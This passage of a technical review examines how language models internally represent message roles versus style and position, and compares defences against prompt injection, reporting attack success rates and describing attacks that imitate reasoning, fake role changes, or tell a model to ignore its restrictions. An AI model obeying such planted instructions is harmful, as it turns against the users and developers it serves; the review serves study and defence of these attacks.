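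Mogford, a professional red-teamer, repeated the gpt-oss-20b experiments on one consumer graphics card. The main effects of style on role scores were in the same direction as in the original, but they were smaller at the original's layer than at an earlier one. He also compared hidden states for passages in the style of reasoning with those for reworded versions, and found that about 95% of the difference lay outside the probe's role directions.

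The 95% figure is weaker evidence for separate features than it looks. Rewording changes vocabulary, rhythm and sentence length, and a handful of role directions would not be expected to capture all of that. Even a random change would lie almost entirely outside four directions in a space with thousands of dimensions. The remaining 5% has to be compared with the share random directions would capture before it can support either view. The figure does show that most of a change in style is unrelated to the role score, so a change in behaviour after rewording could come from the other 95%.

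*Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026), which studied models that play the part of users, also found a weaker link between style and role. It projected the hidden states of written requests onto a direction from assistant to user and compared the results with ratings of communication style, including brevity and informality. The correlation was 0.26, which means that style accounts for about 7% of the variation. Adjusting for length raised it to 0.29. The correlation should be much higher if casual, terse writing and the user role were the same feature. But all of the texts were requests, which presumably differed less from one another than a request differs from a chain of thought, and this may have lowered the correlation.

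*Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that tags affect hidden states independently of style. The researchers placed identical texts in an assistant, a user or a system message and compared the hidden states in 25 open-weight models. In 13 of them, the hidden states for the assistant version were clearly different from those for the other two. Some models could also report the difference. When asked who wrote a message, Qwen3.8-27B answered "you" with a probability of 0.77 if the text was in an assistant message and at most 0.07 otherwise.

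They then edited eight directions per layer in six models, including gpt-oss-20b, so that text in an assistant message had the values it would have had in a user message. The rate of "you" fell to 0.07 or less in all six. The wording never changed, so these models must have had the tag available in their hidden states and used it to answer. This result is hard to reconcile with Ye and colleagues' statement that the role boundary "does not exist in latent space".

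The same edits suggest why role probes might miss the tag. In the gpt-oss and Qwen3.8 models, the edits worked mainly at the tokens that close a message, which role probes leave out. A model's activations could mostly reflect style on the content tokens and still reliably encode the tag at the end of the message. However, 12 of the 25 models had no clear mark for their own messages, and Li, Li and colleagues never tested a tag that conflicted with the style, so their results don't show which would have more influence.

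### A probability close to its ceiling

Alternatively, the tag may have a substantial effect that the softmax hides, because probabilities near 100% hardly change when the underlying raw scores do.

Take a probe with only two roles, user and tool. Userness then depends on the lead L of the user's raw score over the tool's:

Userness = 1 / (1 + e^(−L))

Suppose a user tag adds 2 to this lead and a tool tag subtracts 2. The style adds some amount of its own.

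| Text | Lead from style | Userness with user tag | Userness with tool tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral web text | 0 | 88% | 12% |
| Slightly user-like | 2 | 98% | 50% |
| Strongly user-like | 5 | 99.9% | 95% |

Switching the tag changes the lead by 4 in every row. This reverses the result on neutral text but lowers the percentage by 5 points on strongly user-like text. A table showing only percentages would therefore make the tag wrongly appear to have stopped working in the last row.

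This matches the real results fairly well. The probes reliably identify tags on neutral text, and the same tags barely move the score on conversations. The effect in the retagging table also looks bigger in ratios between the scores than in percentages. In gpt-oss-120b, the average Userness of user text is 23 times its Toolness under the correct tag and 8 times under the tool tag. The ratio falls from 17 to 4 in Nemotron, from 20 to 4 in Qwen, and from more than 1,900 to 9 in gpt-oss-20b.

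These ratios are rough because they come from averages over many tokens. An average of 88% could mean that every token scored 88%, or that 88% of tokens scored almost 100% and the rest almost zero. Saturation would be mild in the first case and severe in the second. Ye and colleagues report average probabilities rather than raw scores, so we can't tell from their figures which case applies.

Saturation would overturn the idea that the tag's influence vanishes, which matters for anyone hoping to strengthen that influence. The finding that style outweighs the tag would still hold. In the last row of the example, style contributes 5 and the tag 2, and the text still scores as the user's. Saturation can't explain the result in the tomato conversation, where a user tag around the reasoning should have lowered CoTness at least slightly compared with no tags, but CoTness rose by two or three points.

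### No "none of these" option

A role probe has to choose among the roles on its list, even when the text has no tags. A linear probe does not necessarily give those roles equal probabilities on unfamiliar input, because activations that slightly favour one role, or the constant b alone, can produce a high probability for that role. Scores on untagged text could therefore differ from chance, about 33%, even if the probes responded only to tags, whereas Ye and colleagues expected them to fall to chance in that case.

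The 83% CoTness for untagged reasoning means that, of the roles available, the hidden states look most like reasoning. It doesn't measure how strongly the model represents the text as its own reasoning. With a sixth option for untagged text, the probe might well have put the same tokens there. The lack of that option doesn't explain why the probe got the roles right. The option was missing for every passage, so its absence would have favoured the same role each time, but the probe gave untagged questions, reasoning and replies three different roles.

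A forced choice also distorts the results for conversations inside tool tags. A tool result can contain a chat log, and a question in that log is both a user's words and part of the tool result. A model that represented both facts would be correct, but the probe has to split its probability between user and tool, so a high Userness score looks like confusion. The score alone doesn't show whether the model would obey the quoted question.

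### Models that rely less on style

Behavioural evidence suggests that style doesn't always override the tag. Edelman and colleagues showed several models conversations and asked whether the message containing a given snippet was a tool result. In one test, they merged several real messages into one, so that the content suggested a different role from the tag. In another, they surrounded random web text, which gave no clue to the role, with imitation tags made of ordinary tokens.

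Gemini 3.6 Flash was rarely misled by content but often failed with imitation tags. GPT-5.4 made more mistakes with misleading content than with imitation tags, and Qwen3.5-27B got both completely wrong. These results measure the models' answers to a question, not their hidden states, so they don't directly contradict the probe results. But they make it risky to extend the finding from four open-weight models to chat models in general.

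The balance also seems to depend on training. When Edelman and colleagues trained their small transformer on examples with misleading content, it learned to ignore the content and began to treat imitation tags as real. Qwen3.5-27B behaved similarly. Training it against misleading content worked very well on new examples of the same kind but raised accuracy on imitation tags to only 36% at best, and training it against imitation tags did not improve accuracy on misleading content. If both cues fed a single feature, one might expect training against either to help more with the other, although the training could also have changed each cue before it reached the feature.

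### Measurements that would separate the explanations

The existing experiments change either the tag or the style. A full comparison would vary both, placing neutral, user-like, assistant-like and reasoning-like text under every tag and under no tag, and would record the raw scores for every token. If the tag shifts the raw score by the same amount in all four styles, the small changes in probability are due to saturation. If the shift shrinks as the style becomes more distinctive, style is suppressing the tag's effect.

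Researchers could test whether the model keeps the tag separate from style by training a new probe on data that includes user-like text under both user and tool tags. If the hidden states represent tag and style separately, the probe could learn to cancel the effect of style. In the two-number example, it would put all its weight on the number that the tag changes and classify the tag perfectly.

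*Readable Before Actionable* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) describes a strict test of whether a probe can tell instructions from data regardless of format. All the texts were in user messages, so "role" here means instruction or data rather than the role tag. Combining 60 contents with six sets of paraphrases, two roles and two formats gave 1,440 prompts. The hardest version reversed the pairing of role and format between training and testing, so a probe that had learned the format would fail. The probes reached an AUC of 0.924 on Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.918 on Llama-3.1-8B, while a classifier using seven surface features reached 0.508. An equivalent test for role tags would train mostly on matching tags and styles and test on mismatched ones.

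The simplest way to supply the missing option is to add untagged text as its own class. Another is to train a separate yes-or-no probe for each role, so that a token can score low on all of them, or high on both user and tool. Edelman and colleagues use one such probe, which predicts only whether a token belongs to a tool result. They also found that probes trained on whole conversations of random tokens detected imitated roles far more reliably than probes trained on single messages, even after they picked the best of more than 100 settings for the single-message probes. Part of what looks like a property of the chat model may therefore come from training the probe on one message at a time.

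The same control also works for behaviour. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) places an identical wrong calculation under different role tags and asks models from several families to check it, so any difference in a model's answers has to come from the tag. Running role probes on the same inputs would show whether the tag can change what a model does even when it hardly changes the role score.

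## Which layers carry the role signal

A role probe reads one layer, so its results depend on which layer the researcher picks. To see how the signal changes with depth, researchers train a separate probe at each layer, test all the probes on the same text, and plot accuracy or average role score against layer number. The resulting curve is called a layer profile.

### What a peak means

A peak in the profile marks the layer where a linear classifier can read the role most easily. The model may compute the role before that layer, and may use it before or after.

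A small calculation shows why. Suppose two roles are equally common, and along the probe's best direction their hidden states form two bell curves with the same spread *s* and with centres a distance *g* apart. A cut-off halfway between the centres then classifies this share of tokens correctly:

accuracy = Φ(g / 2s)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. The figures below are for an invented model.

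| Layer | Gap between roles (g) | Spread (s) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 69% |
| 8 | 4 | 4 | 69% |
| 12 | 4 | 1.5 | 91% |
| 20 | 4 | 4 | 69% |

The gap between roles grows from 1 to 4 across layers 5 to 8, so these layers add most of the role information. Probe accuracy doesn't change there because variation unrelated to role grows just as fast. Layers 9 to 12 add no role information, but they cancel some of the unrelated variation, and accuracy peaks at layer 12. An attention unit in layer 9 could already have used the role information before that peak. By layer 20, accuracy is back to 69%, although the gap is as large as it was at layer 12.

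Each layer's probe also has its own weights, so a score of 80% at both layer 5 and layer 20 may reflect different amounts of signal. Comparing two conditions at the same layer, such as correct and false tags, is safer.

### Tag and style at every depth

Ye and colleagues made this comparison for the 200 conversations described earlier. For each of the four models, they plotted the average Userness of user text and the average Assistantness of assistant text at every layer, with correct tags, with no tags, and with the whole conversation inside tool tags. If the tag began to determine these scores at some layer, the curve for the tool tags would drop towards zero from that layer on.

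The curve for false tags didn't drop in any of the four models. It stayed close to the curve for correct tags, so style outweighed the tag from the early layers onward. The mid-layer results reported earlier are therefore unlikely to be due to the choice of layer.

Ye and colleagues conclude that the tag's influence "vanishes" as the model processes the text, a stronger claim than their curves support. The curve for untagged text often lies between those for correctly tagged and falsely tagged text, as expected if a correct tag raises the score a little and a false tag lowers it a little. Their other description of tags, as "weak offsets", fits this pattern better. The curves also show probabilities, which saturate near 0 and 1, so they could hide a tag effect of constant size.

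Style may dominate in early layers because a word's identity is in its vector before the first layer, whereas information about the tag has to arrive through attention. That alone doesn't explain why style still dominates dozens of layers later. The curves also leave out the tokens that close a message, where some models may hold the tag signal.

### Half depth by default

For most of their results, Ye and colleagues use the middle layer, around layer 12 of 24 in gpt-oss-20b. They chose it because earlier research had found that middle layers tend to represent meaning most clearly, and their layer curves later supported the choice for the comparison of tag and style. Gupta and Tembey also placed their role probes near the middle of two other models, but they describe no test behind the choice. They did select the layer by testing for two other detectors on the same models.

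| What the probe detects | Model | Layer | Share of depth | Basis for the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role | gpt-oss-20b | about 12 of 24 | 50% | Earlier research, then checked across layers |
| Role | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 20 of 40 | 50% | No test described |
| Role | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 16 of 30 | 53% | No test described |
| Whether the prompt contains an injection | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 24 of 40 | 60% | Best accuracy on validation data |
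| Whether the prompt contains an injection | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 20 of 30 | 67% | Best accuracy on validation data |
| Whether the latest tool result contained an injection | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 18 of 40 | 45% | Selected on recorded agent sessions |
| Whether the latest tool result contained an injection | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 10 of 30 | 33% | Selected on recorded agent sessions |

For Gemma, the layer chosen through testing was a third of the way through the model for one injection detector and two thirds of the way through for the other. The best layer for one property is therefore a poor guide to the best layer for another, and using half depth for role probes in these two models is only a convention. Mogford's replication on gpt-oss-20b found larger effects of style at an earlier layer, which is a reason to check that convention.

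Layer numbers are also only roughly comparable between studies, so a difference of one or two layers means little. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, only every fourth layer has full attention, so neighbouring layers may differ in how much information they can draw from a distant tag. Gupta and Tembey take the vector partway through a layer, after attention and a rescaling step, whereas other studies take it at the end of the layer.

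A researcher could choose the layer using ordinary labelled conversations and then keep it fixed for the experiments on attacks. Trying all 40 layers on the attacks and reporting the best one would make the probe look better than it is.

### A source signal in every token

Several research groups have altered language models so that every token carries its own source signal and the model doesn't have to rely on a distant tag. The application supplies the source labels, so an attacker who controls only the text of a web page can't change them. These models are useful for studying which layers carry the role signal because the researchers know exactly where it enters.

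The simplest design is that of Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, who add a learned vector to each token at the input:

input for token *m* = T[x(m)] + S[h(m)]

T is the model's usual table of token vectors, x(m) is the token, and h(m) is its source: 0 for system, 1 for user, 2 for outside data and 3 for the model's own output. S is a new table with one vector per source. For a model with hidden states of 4,096 numbers, S has only 4 × 4,096 = 16,384 entries. The researchers train S with the rest of the model during instruction tuning. They argue that ordinary templates mark the source on only a few tokens, and that this signal probably fades in long inputs.

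Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, distinguish only instructions from data, and they rotate the data instead of shifting it. Instruction tokens keep their usual vectors. For data tokens, the model takes the numbers in pairs and turns each pair by 90 degrees:

(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄, …) → (−x₂, x₁, −x₄, x₃, …)

The rotation is fixed, so it adds no parameters. If "sunny" has the vector (2, 1) in an instruction, it has (−1, 2) in a web page. Segment embeddings instead add the same vector to every data token. If that vector were (0.5, −0.5), "sunny" would have (2.5, 0.5) in the web page.

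A rotation doesn't guarantee that a linear probe can tell instruction tokens from data tokens. Suppose the vocabulary had just two words, with instruction vectors (2, 1) and (−2, −1). A 90-degree rotation would give them the data vectors (−1, 2) and (1, −2). The four points form a square with the instruction versions at opposite corners, so no straight line separates them from the data versions. Whether a linear probe can read the source therefore depends on how the real token vectors are arranged, which has to be measured.

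### Layer profiles of the altered models

Zverev and colleagues made this measurement in an experiment that also tested behaviour. They started with models that had only been pretrained, and fine-tuned three versions of each on the same 51,800 examples of instructions, inputs and answers. One version used segment embeddings, another used the rotation, and the standard version used special tokens around instructions and data, and a prompt explaining which was which. The training examples contained no attacks, so none of the versions learned to resist particular ones.

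The layer profiles come from 517 prompts. In half of them, a randomly chosen instruction replaced the data, so that the wording would reveal less about a token's role. At each layer of Llama 3.1 8B, a logistic regression was trained to tell instruction tokens from data tokens and tested on 30% of the dataset.

In the standard version, the probe could reliably separate the two only after several layers. With segment embeddings, accuracy was 100% at the input but fell in later layers to roughly the standard version's level. With the rotation, accuracy was also 100% at the input and remained the highest of all the versions throughout. The other models showed much the same pattern.

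The profile of the standard version across layers is hard to interpret as a role signal. The data come after the instructions in these prompts, so a probe could use position. The text under the two labels is also not matched, as it is in the training data for role probes. Instructions and data also became separable after several layers in the original pretrained model, which had no training on the special tokens. Something other than learned roles must explain at least part of that separability, perhaps position or the words "Instruction" and "Input" in the template.

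### Separability and behaviour in the same models

The same three versions of Llama 3.1 8B were also tested on eight sets of attacks. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded, so lower is better. The attacks in the first four sets are instructions hidden in the data, while in the last four the user tries to make the model break a rule it has been given.

| Measure | Standard version | Segment embeddings | Rotation (ASIDE) |
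|---|---|---|---|
| Source readable at the input | Not reliably | Perfectly | Perfectly |
| Source readable in later layers | Reliably | About the same as standard | Best of the three |
| BIPIA, text | 13.6% | 11.0% | 4.1% |
| BIPIA, code | 22.8% | 19.5% | 9.2% |
| StruQ, attack after the data | 43.3% | 42.1% | 41.3% |
| StruQ, attack before and after the data | 50.5% | 53.2% | 47.3% |
| TensorTrust | 49.9% | 52.9% | 36.6% |
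| Gandalf | 65.5% | 60.2% | 50.5% |
| Purple | 82.2% | 84.7% | 79.9% |
| RuLES | 66.0% | 76.4% | 78.4% |

Separability in the later layers matched the results better than separability at the input. The version with segment embeddings was perfectly separable at the input, but it did better than the standard version on four sets and worse on the other four. In the later layers, its separability was level with the standard version's. The rotation stayed more separable than both in those layers and had the lowest attack rate on seven of the eight sets, but it did 12 points worse than the standard version on RuLES.

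The rotation also improved results on a direct test of whether models separate instructions from data. Zverev and colleagues placed an unrelated instruction either among the instructions or in the data, and scored each model on whether it followed that instruction in the first case but not the second. Llama 3.1 8B scored 83.1% with the rotation and 65.9% with segment embeddings. Across six models, the rotation raised the score by 12 to 44 points over the standard version.

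This is still a comparison of three versions, and the rotation could help for reasons that the probe doesn't capture. Other results from the same study suggest that the link is loose:

- **Similar profiles, different gains.** The standard versions of Qwen3 8B and Llama 2 7B both fell for 45.3% of the StruQ attacks placed before and after the data. The rotation cut this to 7.6% in Qwen3 8B, where results varied a lot between runs of the standard version, but in Llama 2 7B the rate was 50.2%.
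- **Readable sources, poor separation.** The original Llama 2 13B scored 48.3% on the separation test, against 67.3% for its standard fine-tuned version. The original carried out instructions slightly more often (65% against 60%), so a general failure to follow them doesn't explain the gap.
- **More distance, worse behaviour.** For Qwen3 8B, the researchers tried angles from 22.5 to 180 degrees. The separation score peaked at 90 degrees, with 71.4%, and fell at larger angles. But a rotation by θ moves a vector of length *v* by 2v · sin(θ/2), which is 1.4v at 90 degrees and 2v at 180. Moving the data vectors further away made the behaviour worse.

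The last result makes sense if the model has to reuse what it learned in pretraining. Reversing a vector's direction may mark the word's source very clearly but still make the word harder for the model to process.

The evidence that the rotation itself affects behaviour is firmer. In the trained ASIDE model, Zverev and colleagues removed the rotation from only the tokens of an instruction planted in the data. The model then carried out that instruction almost twice as often. This shows that the model uses the signal supplied at the input, but not which layer uses it.

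A second probe detects whether text reads as an instruction. The researchers placed it at layer 15 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B, where it was most accurate. It gave a positive reading on 39% of the tokens of planted instructions in the standard version of the model and 15% in the ASIDE version. On data tokens overall, the rate fell from 12% to 5%. So the rotation seems to make commands in the data look less like commands halfway through the network.

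The ASIDE paper also tests whether the model learns to undo the rotation in its first few layers. It compares the last token's hidden state in the ASIDE and standard versions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The similarity began near 0, reached 0.8 at layer 8 and ended at about 0.7. With segment embeddings in place of the rotation, it rose above 0.9 by layer 9. The rotation evidently leaves a more lasting difference than segment embeddings do, but cosine similarity can't show that the difference concerns the source. Two standard versions from separate training runs might also score below 1, so comparing them would provide the missing baseline.

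Zverev and colleagues' weak results for segment embeddings conflict with those of Wu and colleagues, who used Llama-2-13B, similar training data and the same kinds of attack. In Wu's study, the average share of StruQ attacks that failed rose from 50.6% with special tokens to 66.4% with segment embeddings. In Zverev's, the figures for the same model were 54.7% and 55.8%. The difference is largest for an attack that imitates a change of role by putting a fake reply into the data, as if the first task were over, and then a new instruction. Segment embeddings stopped 40.4% of these attacks in Wu's study and 1.4% in Zverev's. The benefit seems to depend heavily on details of training, and the layer profile comes only from Zverev's study, where segment embeddings barely helped.

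### Repeating the signal at every layer

A fixed vector at the input can become harder to read even if no layer removes it. Suppose the source vector has length 1 and the rest of the hidden state has length 2 at the input and 50 by layer 20. Each layer rescales the hidden state before processing it, so the source's contribution shrinks along with its share of the total. Kariyappa and Suh (2025), in *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations*, suspected that signals given only at the input lose force with depth, and therefore add a new one at every layer:

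x′(i, j) = x(i, j) + S(j)[k(i)]

Here x(i, j) is the hidden state of token *i* as it enters layer *j*, k(i) is the token's privilege level, and S(j) is layer *j*'s table of learned vectors. The method adds one more vector after the last layer. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, so three privilege levels require (32 + 1) × 3 × 4,096 = 405,504 new parameters, about 0.005% of the model. There is a precedent in how transformers encode word order, since early designs added position at the input and many later ones supply it within the attention of every layer.

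The segment embedding results fit this suspicion, since their advantage over the standard version disappeared in the later layers. Kariyappa and Suh tested the idea on behaviour by training versions of three models, of 3 to 8 billion parameters, with special tokens, segment embeddings, or a signal at every layer, using the same training procedure each time. Attackers with access to the model's gradients then searched for text that would make the model follow a planted instruction. Their success rate was 1.6 to 9.2 times lower with the signal at every layer than with the earlier methods, with little loss in the quality of ordinary answers.

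A layer profile would be less informative for this design than for the others. If the model adds a distinct vector for each source at each layer, a probe placed just after that step would probably find the source easily at every depth, even if nothing later in the network used it. A better test would remove the added vector at one layer at a time and measure how often attacks succeed, which would show where the model relies on the signal.

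### Limiting attention by source

The other designs leave it to training to decide what the model does with the source signal. Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, also restrict directly which sources can influence which tokens. Their Provenance-Aware Transformers use four labels: 0 for the system prompt, 1 for the model's own text, 2 for the user and other trusted content, and 3 for untrusted data. The input resembles segment embeddings, with an added learned multiplier α that can keep the source vector from becoming too small:

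x(i) = T[t(i)] + α · E[r(i)]

where t(i) is the token, r(i) is its label and E holds the four source vectors. The labels also enter the attention score, which determines how much token *i* takes from token *j*:

a(i, j) = q(i) · k(j) / √d + B[r(i), r(j)]

The first term is the usual attention score, based on a query vector from token *i* and a key vector from token *j*, each with *d* numbers. B is a 4 × 4 table shared by every layer. Before the final stage of training, the researchers set its entries to a large negative number where the model's own text or the user's text attends to untrusted data, and to zero everywhere else. Suppose a token in the reply would otherwise give equal weight to one user token and one untrusted token. With an entry of −5 in B, the untrusted token's share drops from 50% to e⁻⁵ / (1 + e⁻⁵), or 0.7%.

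The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded against LLaMA-3-8B on three of the test sets. The first resembles the training data, while the other two contain unfamiliar tasks and attacks.

| Version | SEP | DataSentinel | Math-Tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 32.5% | 24.1% | 17.2% |
| Fine-tuned against attacks, no source components | 0.8% | 8.6% | 0.3% |
| Full design | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
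| Full design with B set to zero after training | 72.0% | 89.7% | 67.6% |

Most of the improvement came from fine-tuning alone. The source components made a visible difference only on DataSentinel, which has just 178 examples. They mattered more for Mistral-7B. On a larger set of unfamiliar tasks, 17.8% of attacks against it succeeded after ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 0.03% with the full design.

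The last row is the most relevant to probing. Setting B to zero left the source vectors at the input in place, so the model still received every label, but it followed the attacks more often than the original model did. A source signal can evidently be present without helping the model resist attacks. This doesn't prove that source vectors are useless on their own, because the model was trained with B on and so had little training pressure to use them in another way. Removing B also put the model in a state that never occurred in training.

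Zhang and colleagues pose six research questions, none of which involves probing the layers. Probing each layer with B switched on and off would show whether the source remains readable in deep layers even when the defence fails, or whether the source vectors weaken when attention does not reinforce them.

The near-zero attack rates also depend on unusually precise labels. In the training data and the matching test set, only the planted instruction was labeled untrusted, while the document around it was labeled trusted. Developers of a real application don't know where in a web page an attack begins, so they would have to label the whole page untrusted. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their design then suppresses the useful content along with the attack.

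## How the role signal changes with position and in long contexts

A system prompt normally comes first, so a model could learn to identify it mainly by its position rather than its tag. Ye and colleagues tested whether gpt-oss-20b does this, using the same probes as in their experiments on tag and style.

They took 200 conversations from OpenAssistant and ToxicChat, removed all the tags and shuffled the turns. They then added one correctly tagged message, the model's default system prompt, either at the start or at token 100. If Systemness followed the tag, it would be low in the untagged text and jump inside the system prompt.

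With the system prompt at token 100, the untagged text at the beginning scored close to 100% Systemness, and the score fell almost steadily from there. The tagged system prompt scored about 5%, much like the untagged text just before it. Position outweighed both the tag and the style, which was very typical of a system prompt (it begins "You are ChatGPT").

Ye and colleagues conclude that position and tag both affect the same internal feature, and that position has the stronger effect. On this view, swapping the system and user instructions often doesn't change the model's behaviour because the model treats whatever comes first as the system's text. Their conclusion would also explain an earlier finding that system prompts lose priority as they get longer. However, they tested only one model, and they note that training on system prompts varies a lot between models.

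The near-100% score for untagged text also calls for caution, because a tag always came before the text in the probe's training data, so hidden states at the start of an untagged context are unlike those it was trained on. Many models also put much of their attention on the first token, which can make the earliest hidden states unusual, and the probe must still assign them a role.

### Why a probe trained without position cues can show a position effect

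Position did not predict the tag in the training data, because each text occupied the same positions under every tag. But position can still affect the probe's scores afterwards, as style can. If the model marks early tokens with a vector that points partly in the same direction as the effect of a system tag, those tokens will get higher Systemness scores.

Suppose Systemness depends on the system role's lead in raw score over the other roles, as in the earlier two-role example. A system tag adds 2 to the lead and a user tag subtracts 2. Position adds 5 at the very start and, from token 100 onward, subtracts 5.

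| Token | Lead from tag | Lead from position | Systemness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untagged, at the start | 0 | 5 | 99% |
| In a system message inserted at token 100 | 2 | −5 | 5% |
| In a user message, at the start | −2 | 5 | 95% |
| 100 tokens into a system message that opens the context | 2 | −5 | 5% |

The first two rows match the experiment. The last two are cases from the probe's training data, and the probe would get both wrong. Mistakes in the first 50 tokens would barely lower its accuracy, because they make up only 5% of a 1,024-token text. But if the probe were also wrong from token 100 onward, it would misclassify 90% of the system-tagged text and fail the accuracy check on held-out web text that Ye and colleagues require.

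So the token's index is probably not the whole cue, and the model may be responding to whether a message opens the context. In the training sequences for gpt-oss-20b, the tag presumably came at or near the start, while the system prompt at token 100 had other text before it. A 1,000-token system message at the start of the context would distinguish these explanations. If Systemness stays high to the end of the message, the signal depends on where the message begins.

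### How a score builds up within a passage

Role scores also change within a single passage. For the 313 attacks that imitate reasoning inside a user message, Ye and colleagues averaged CoTness at each token position. The imitation's score started low, climbed quickly, and eventually matched or exceeded that of the model's genuine reasoning. Versions reworded as ordinary prose never scored that high.

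A build-up is likely because tokens attend only backward. The first token of the imitation is preceded only by the user's request, while later tokens can also draw on the imitation itself. If the request had 40 tokens and attention were spread evenly, the imitation would receive 20% of the attention after 10 tokens, 50% after 40 and 80% after 160.

The average curve may make the rise in CoTness look more gradual than it is. If CoTness jumped at a different token in each attack, the average would still rise smoothly. Ye and colleagues call the rise "progressive conviction" and suggest it might explain why some attacks work better when they are very long, but they did not test this.

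The genuine reasoning scored consistently high in the same plots, even though it had the same style as the imitation. The tag may matter most at the beginning of a passage, before much styled text has accumulated. The retagging experiments averaged scores over whole passages, which would hide such an effect. But genuine reasoning also begins in a different place from the imitation, so the tag is not the only possible cause.

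### Stand-ins for role in fine-tuned models

Behavioural evidence had already suggested that position matters. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked in *The Illusion of Role Separation* whether training a model to respect roles teaches it to recognise the roles themselves or only cues that usually accompany them.

They first fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on data based on the instruction hierarchy. The test used a system prompt that told the model to refuse certain requests, such as specific investment advice, and a further sentence that told it to ignore that restriction. The fine-tuned model refused 99.8% of the time when this sentence was in the user message and 99.2% when it was in the system prompt. The original model refused 100% of the time when the sentence was in the user message and 74% when it was in the system prompt, so its behavior depended more on the sentence's source. Fine-tuning had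 apparently taught the model to react to a suspicious sentence wherever it appeared.

For the main experiments, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about 2,300 examples that contained no attacks. In each example, the system prompt set a task, and the user message could be read either as material for that task or as a separate request. In one, the task is to decide whether a question calls for a fact, an opinion or a hypothetical, and the user message is "What if humans could live forever?" The correct reply is "Hypothetical". They then tested the model as a password checker under attack. The table shows how often it responded correctly.

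| Attack | Original model | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned, with swapped examples added | Fine-tuned, with a gap in position numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf Summarization | 10% | 90% | 94% | 85% |
| Gandalf Ignore | 0% | 86% | 94% | 94% |
| TensorTrust extraction | 4% | 33% | 96% | 62% |
| TensorTrust hijacking | 4% | 33% | 72% | 37% |

The model behind the encouraging results in the second column had partly learned to go by the type of task. It obeyed a user who asked it to check the grammar of "Access Granted", a task similar to those in the system prompts it was trained on. When the researchers swapped the contents of the system and user messages, its replies hardly changed. They corrected this by adding swapped examples to the training data, which produced the results in the third column.

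The improved model turned out to rely on closeness to the start of the text. General sentences such as "You are an AI assistant" made the model much easier to attack when they came before the key instruction, but had a much smaller effect when they came after it. In a simplified attack that tried to make the model start its reply with a particular word, inserting the first such sentences cut accuracy from 100% to below 50%.

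The added sentences carried meaning of their own, so Wang and colleagues tried two cleaner tests. The first put blank filler between the start and the key instruction. The second changed only the position numbers that the model receives, as if the instruction came later. In both cases, as the distance grew, the model gradually stopped treating the system prompt as an instruction. The second test is particularly convincing because the words and their order stayed the same.

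Their remedy also uses position numbers. In Llama models, the attention score between two tokens depends partly on the difference between their position numbers. They left a gap of *d* between the last system token and the first user token and kept the numbering consecutive within each message. In their example, a system instruction begins at position 4 and a user instruction at position 12, a distance of 8. Setting *d* = 512 increases this to 520, which gives the model a strong cue to the boundary at every token.

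The fourth column of the table shows the results with the original 2,300 examples. Accuracy rose most on extraction attacks, from 33% to 62%, and fell slightly on one of the other attacks. On Gemma-2-9b-it, the gap raised accuracy from 70% to 92% on extraction and from 37% to 50% on hijacking. Training the vectors of the tag tokens had little effect in Llama, with accuracy of 35% on extraction and 32% on hijacking. When the training data included swapped examples, the gap also made both models less sensitive to sentences placed before the key instruction. Llama's accuracy on ordinary passwords was 96 to 97% with the gap and 98% without it.

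The gap gives the model a stronger position cue rather than teaching it to read the tag. The application controls this cue, much as it controls the source labels in segment embeddings. The experiments used one system message and one user message, and a long conversation with alternating turns would need a more complex numbering scheme.

Ye and colleagues say that their Systemness result confirms Wang and colleagues' position hypothesis at the level of mechanism. The two results are consistent, but they come from different models, and moving the system prompt to token 100 changed both its position and the text before it. Measuring Systemness while changing only the position numbers would better test whether the same mechanism explains both results.

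### Beyond the first thousand tokens

The role probes were trained on texts of 1,024 tokens. An agent that reads web pages and runs programs can accumulate tens of thousands of tokens, and high accuracy at token 800 does not show that the probes are accurate at token 50,000. No arXiv paper posted since June 2025 appears to have measured role probes that far into a context.

Related measurements suggest that parts of the signal could weaken over the course of a message. Li, Li and colleagues placed identical texts in assistant, user and system messages and compared the first third of each message with the last third. In Qwen3.8-27B, the difference between the assistant version and the other two kept 99% of its size in the last third, while the difference between the user and system versions kept 50%. For comparison, the difference caused by changing one ordinary word in a sentence before the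 message kept 39%.

This makes the distinction between system and user, which matters most for privilege, much more like an ordinary word than like the signal that marks the model's own messages. But the messages had only 49 to 65 tokens, and the difference may stop shrinking once it has halved.

Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, measured a similar kind of fading over about 2,000 tokens. The experiment gave small models two different prompts followed by the same text, and tracked the difference between the hidden states in that text. After *t* tokens, the difference had shrunk roughly in proportion to

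t^(−α), with α between about 0.55 and 0.7 in the trained models beyond their first layers

The role signal weakens in long contexts mainly because the prompt's share of attention is diluted. If attention were spread evenly, a prompt of P tokens followed by t tokens of text would receive P / (P + t) of it, which shrinks as t grows. If the difference decays as t^(−α) with α = 0.6, going from 1,000 to 50,000 tokens would leave 50^(−0.6), or about 10%, of it.

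That calculation extrapolates to 25 times the length of the longest texts in the experiment, and Xiang varied the wording of prompts, not role tags. Chat training encourages models to keep attending to tags, so their effect might fade more slowly. A message deep in the context also has its own tag close by, but that tag could still be diluted. If attention were spread evenly, a three-token tag at depth 50,000 would receive only 0.006% of the total, however near it was. Real attention is far from even, so researchers would need to measure how quickly the effect of tags fades.

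### An experiment at increasing depth

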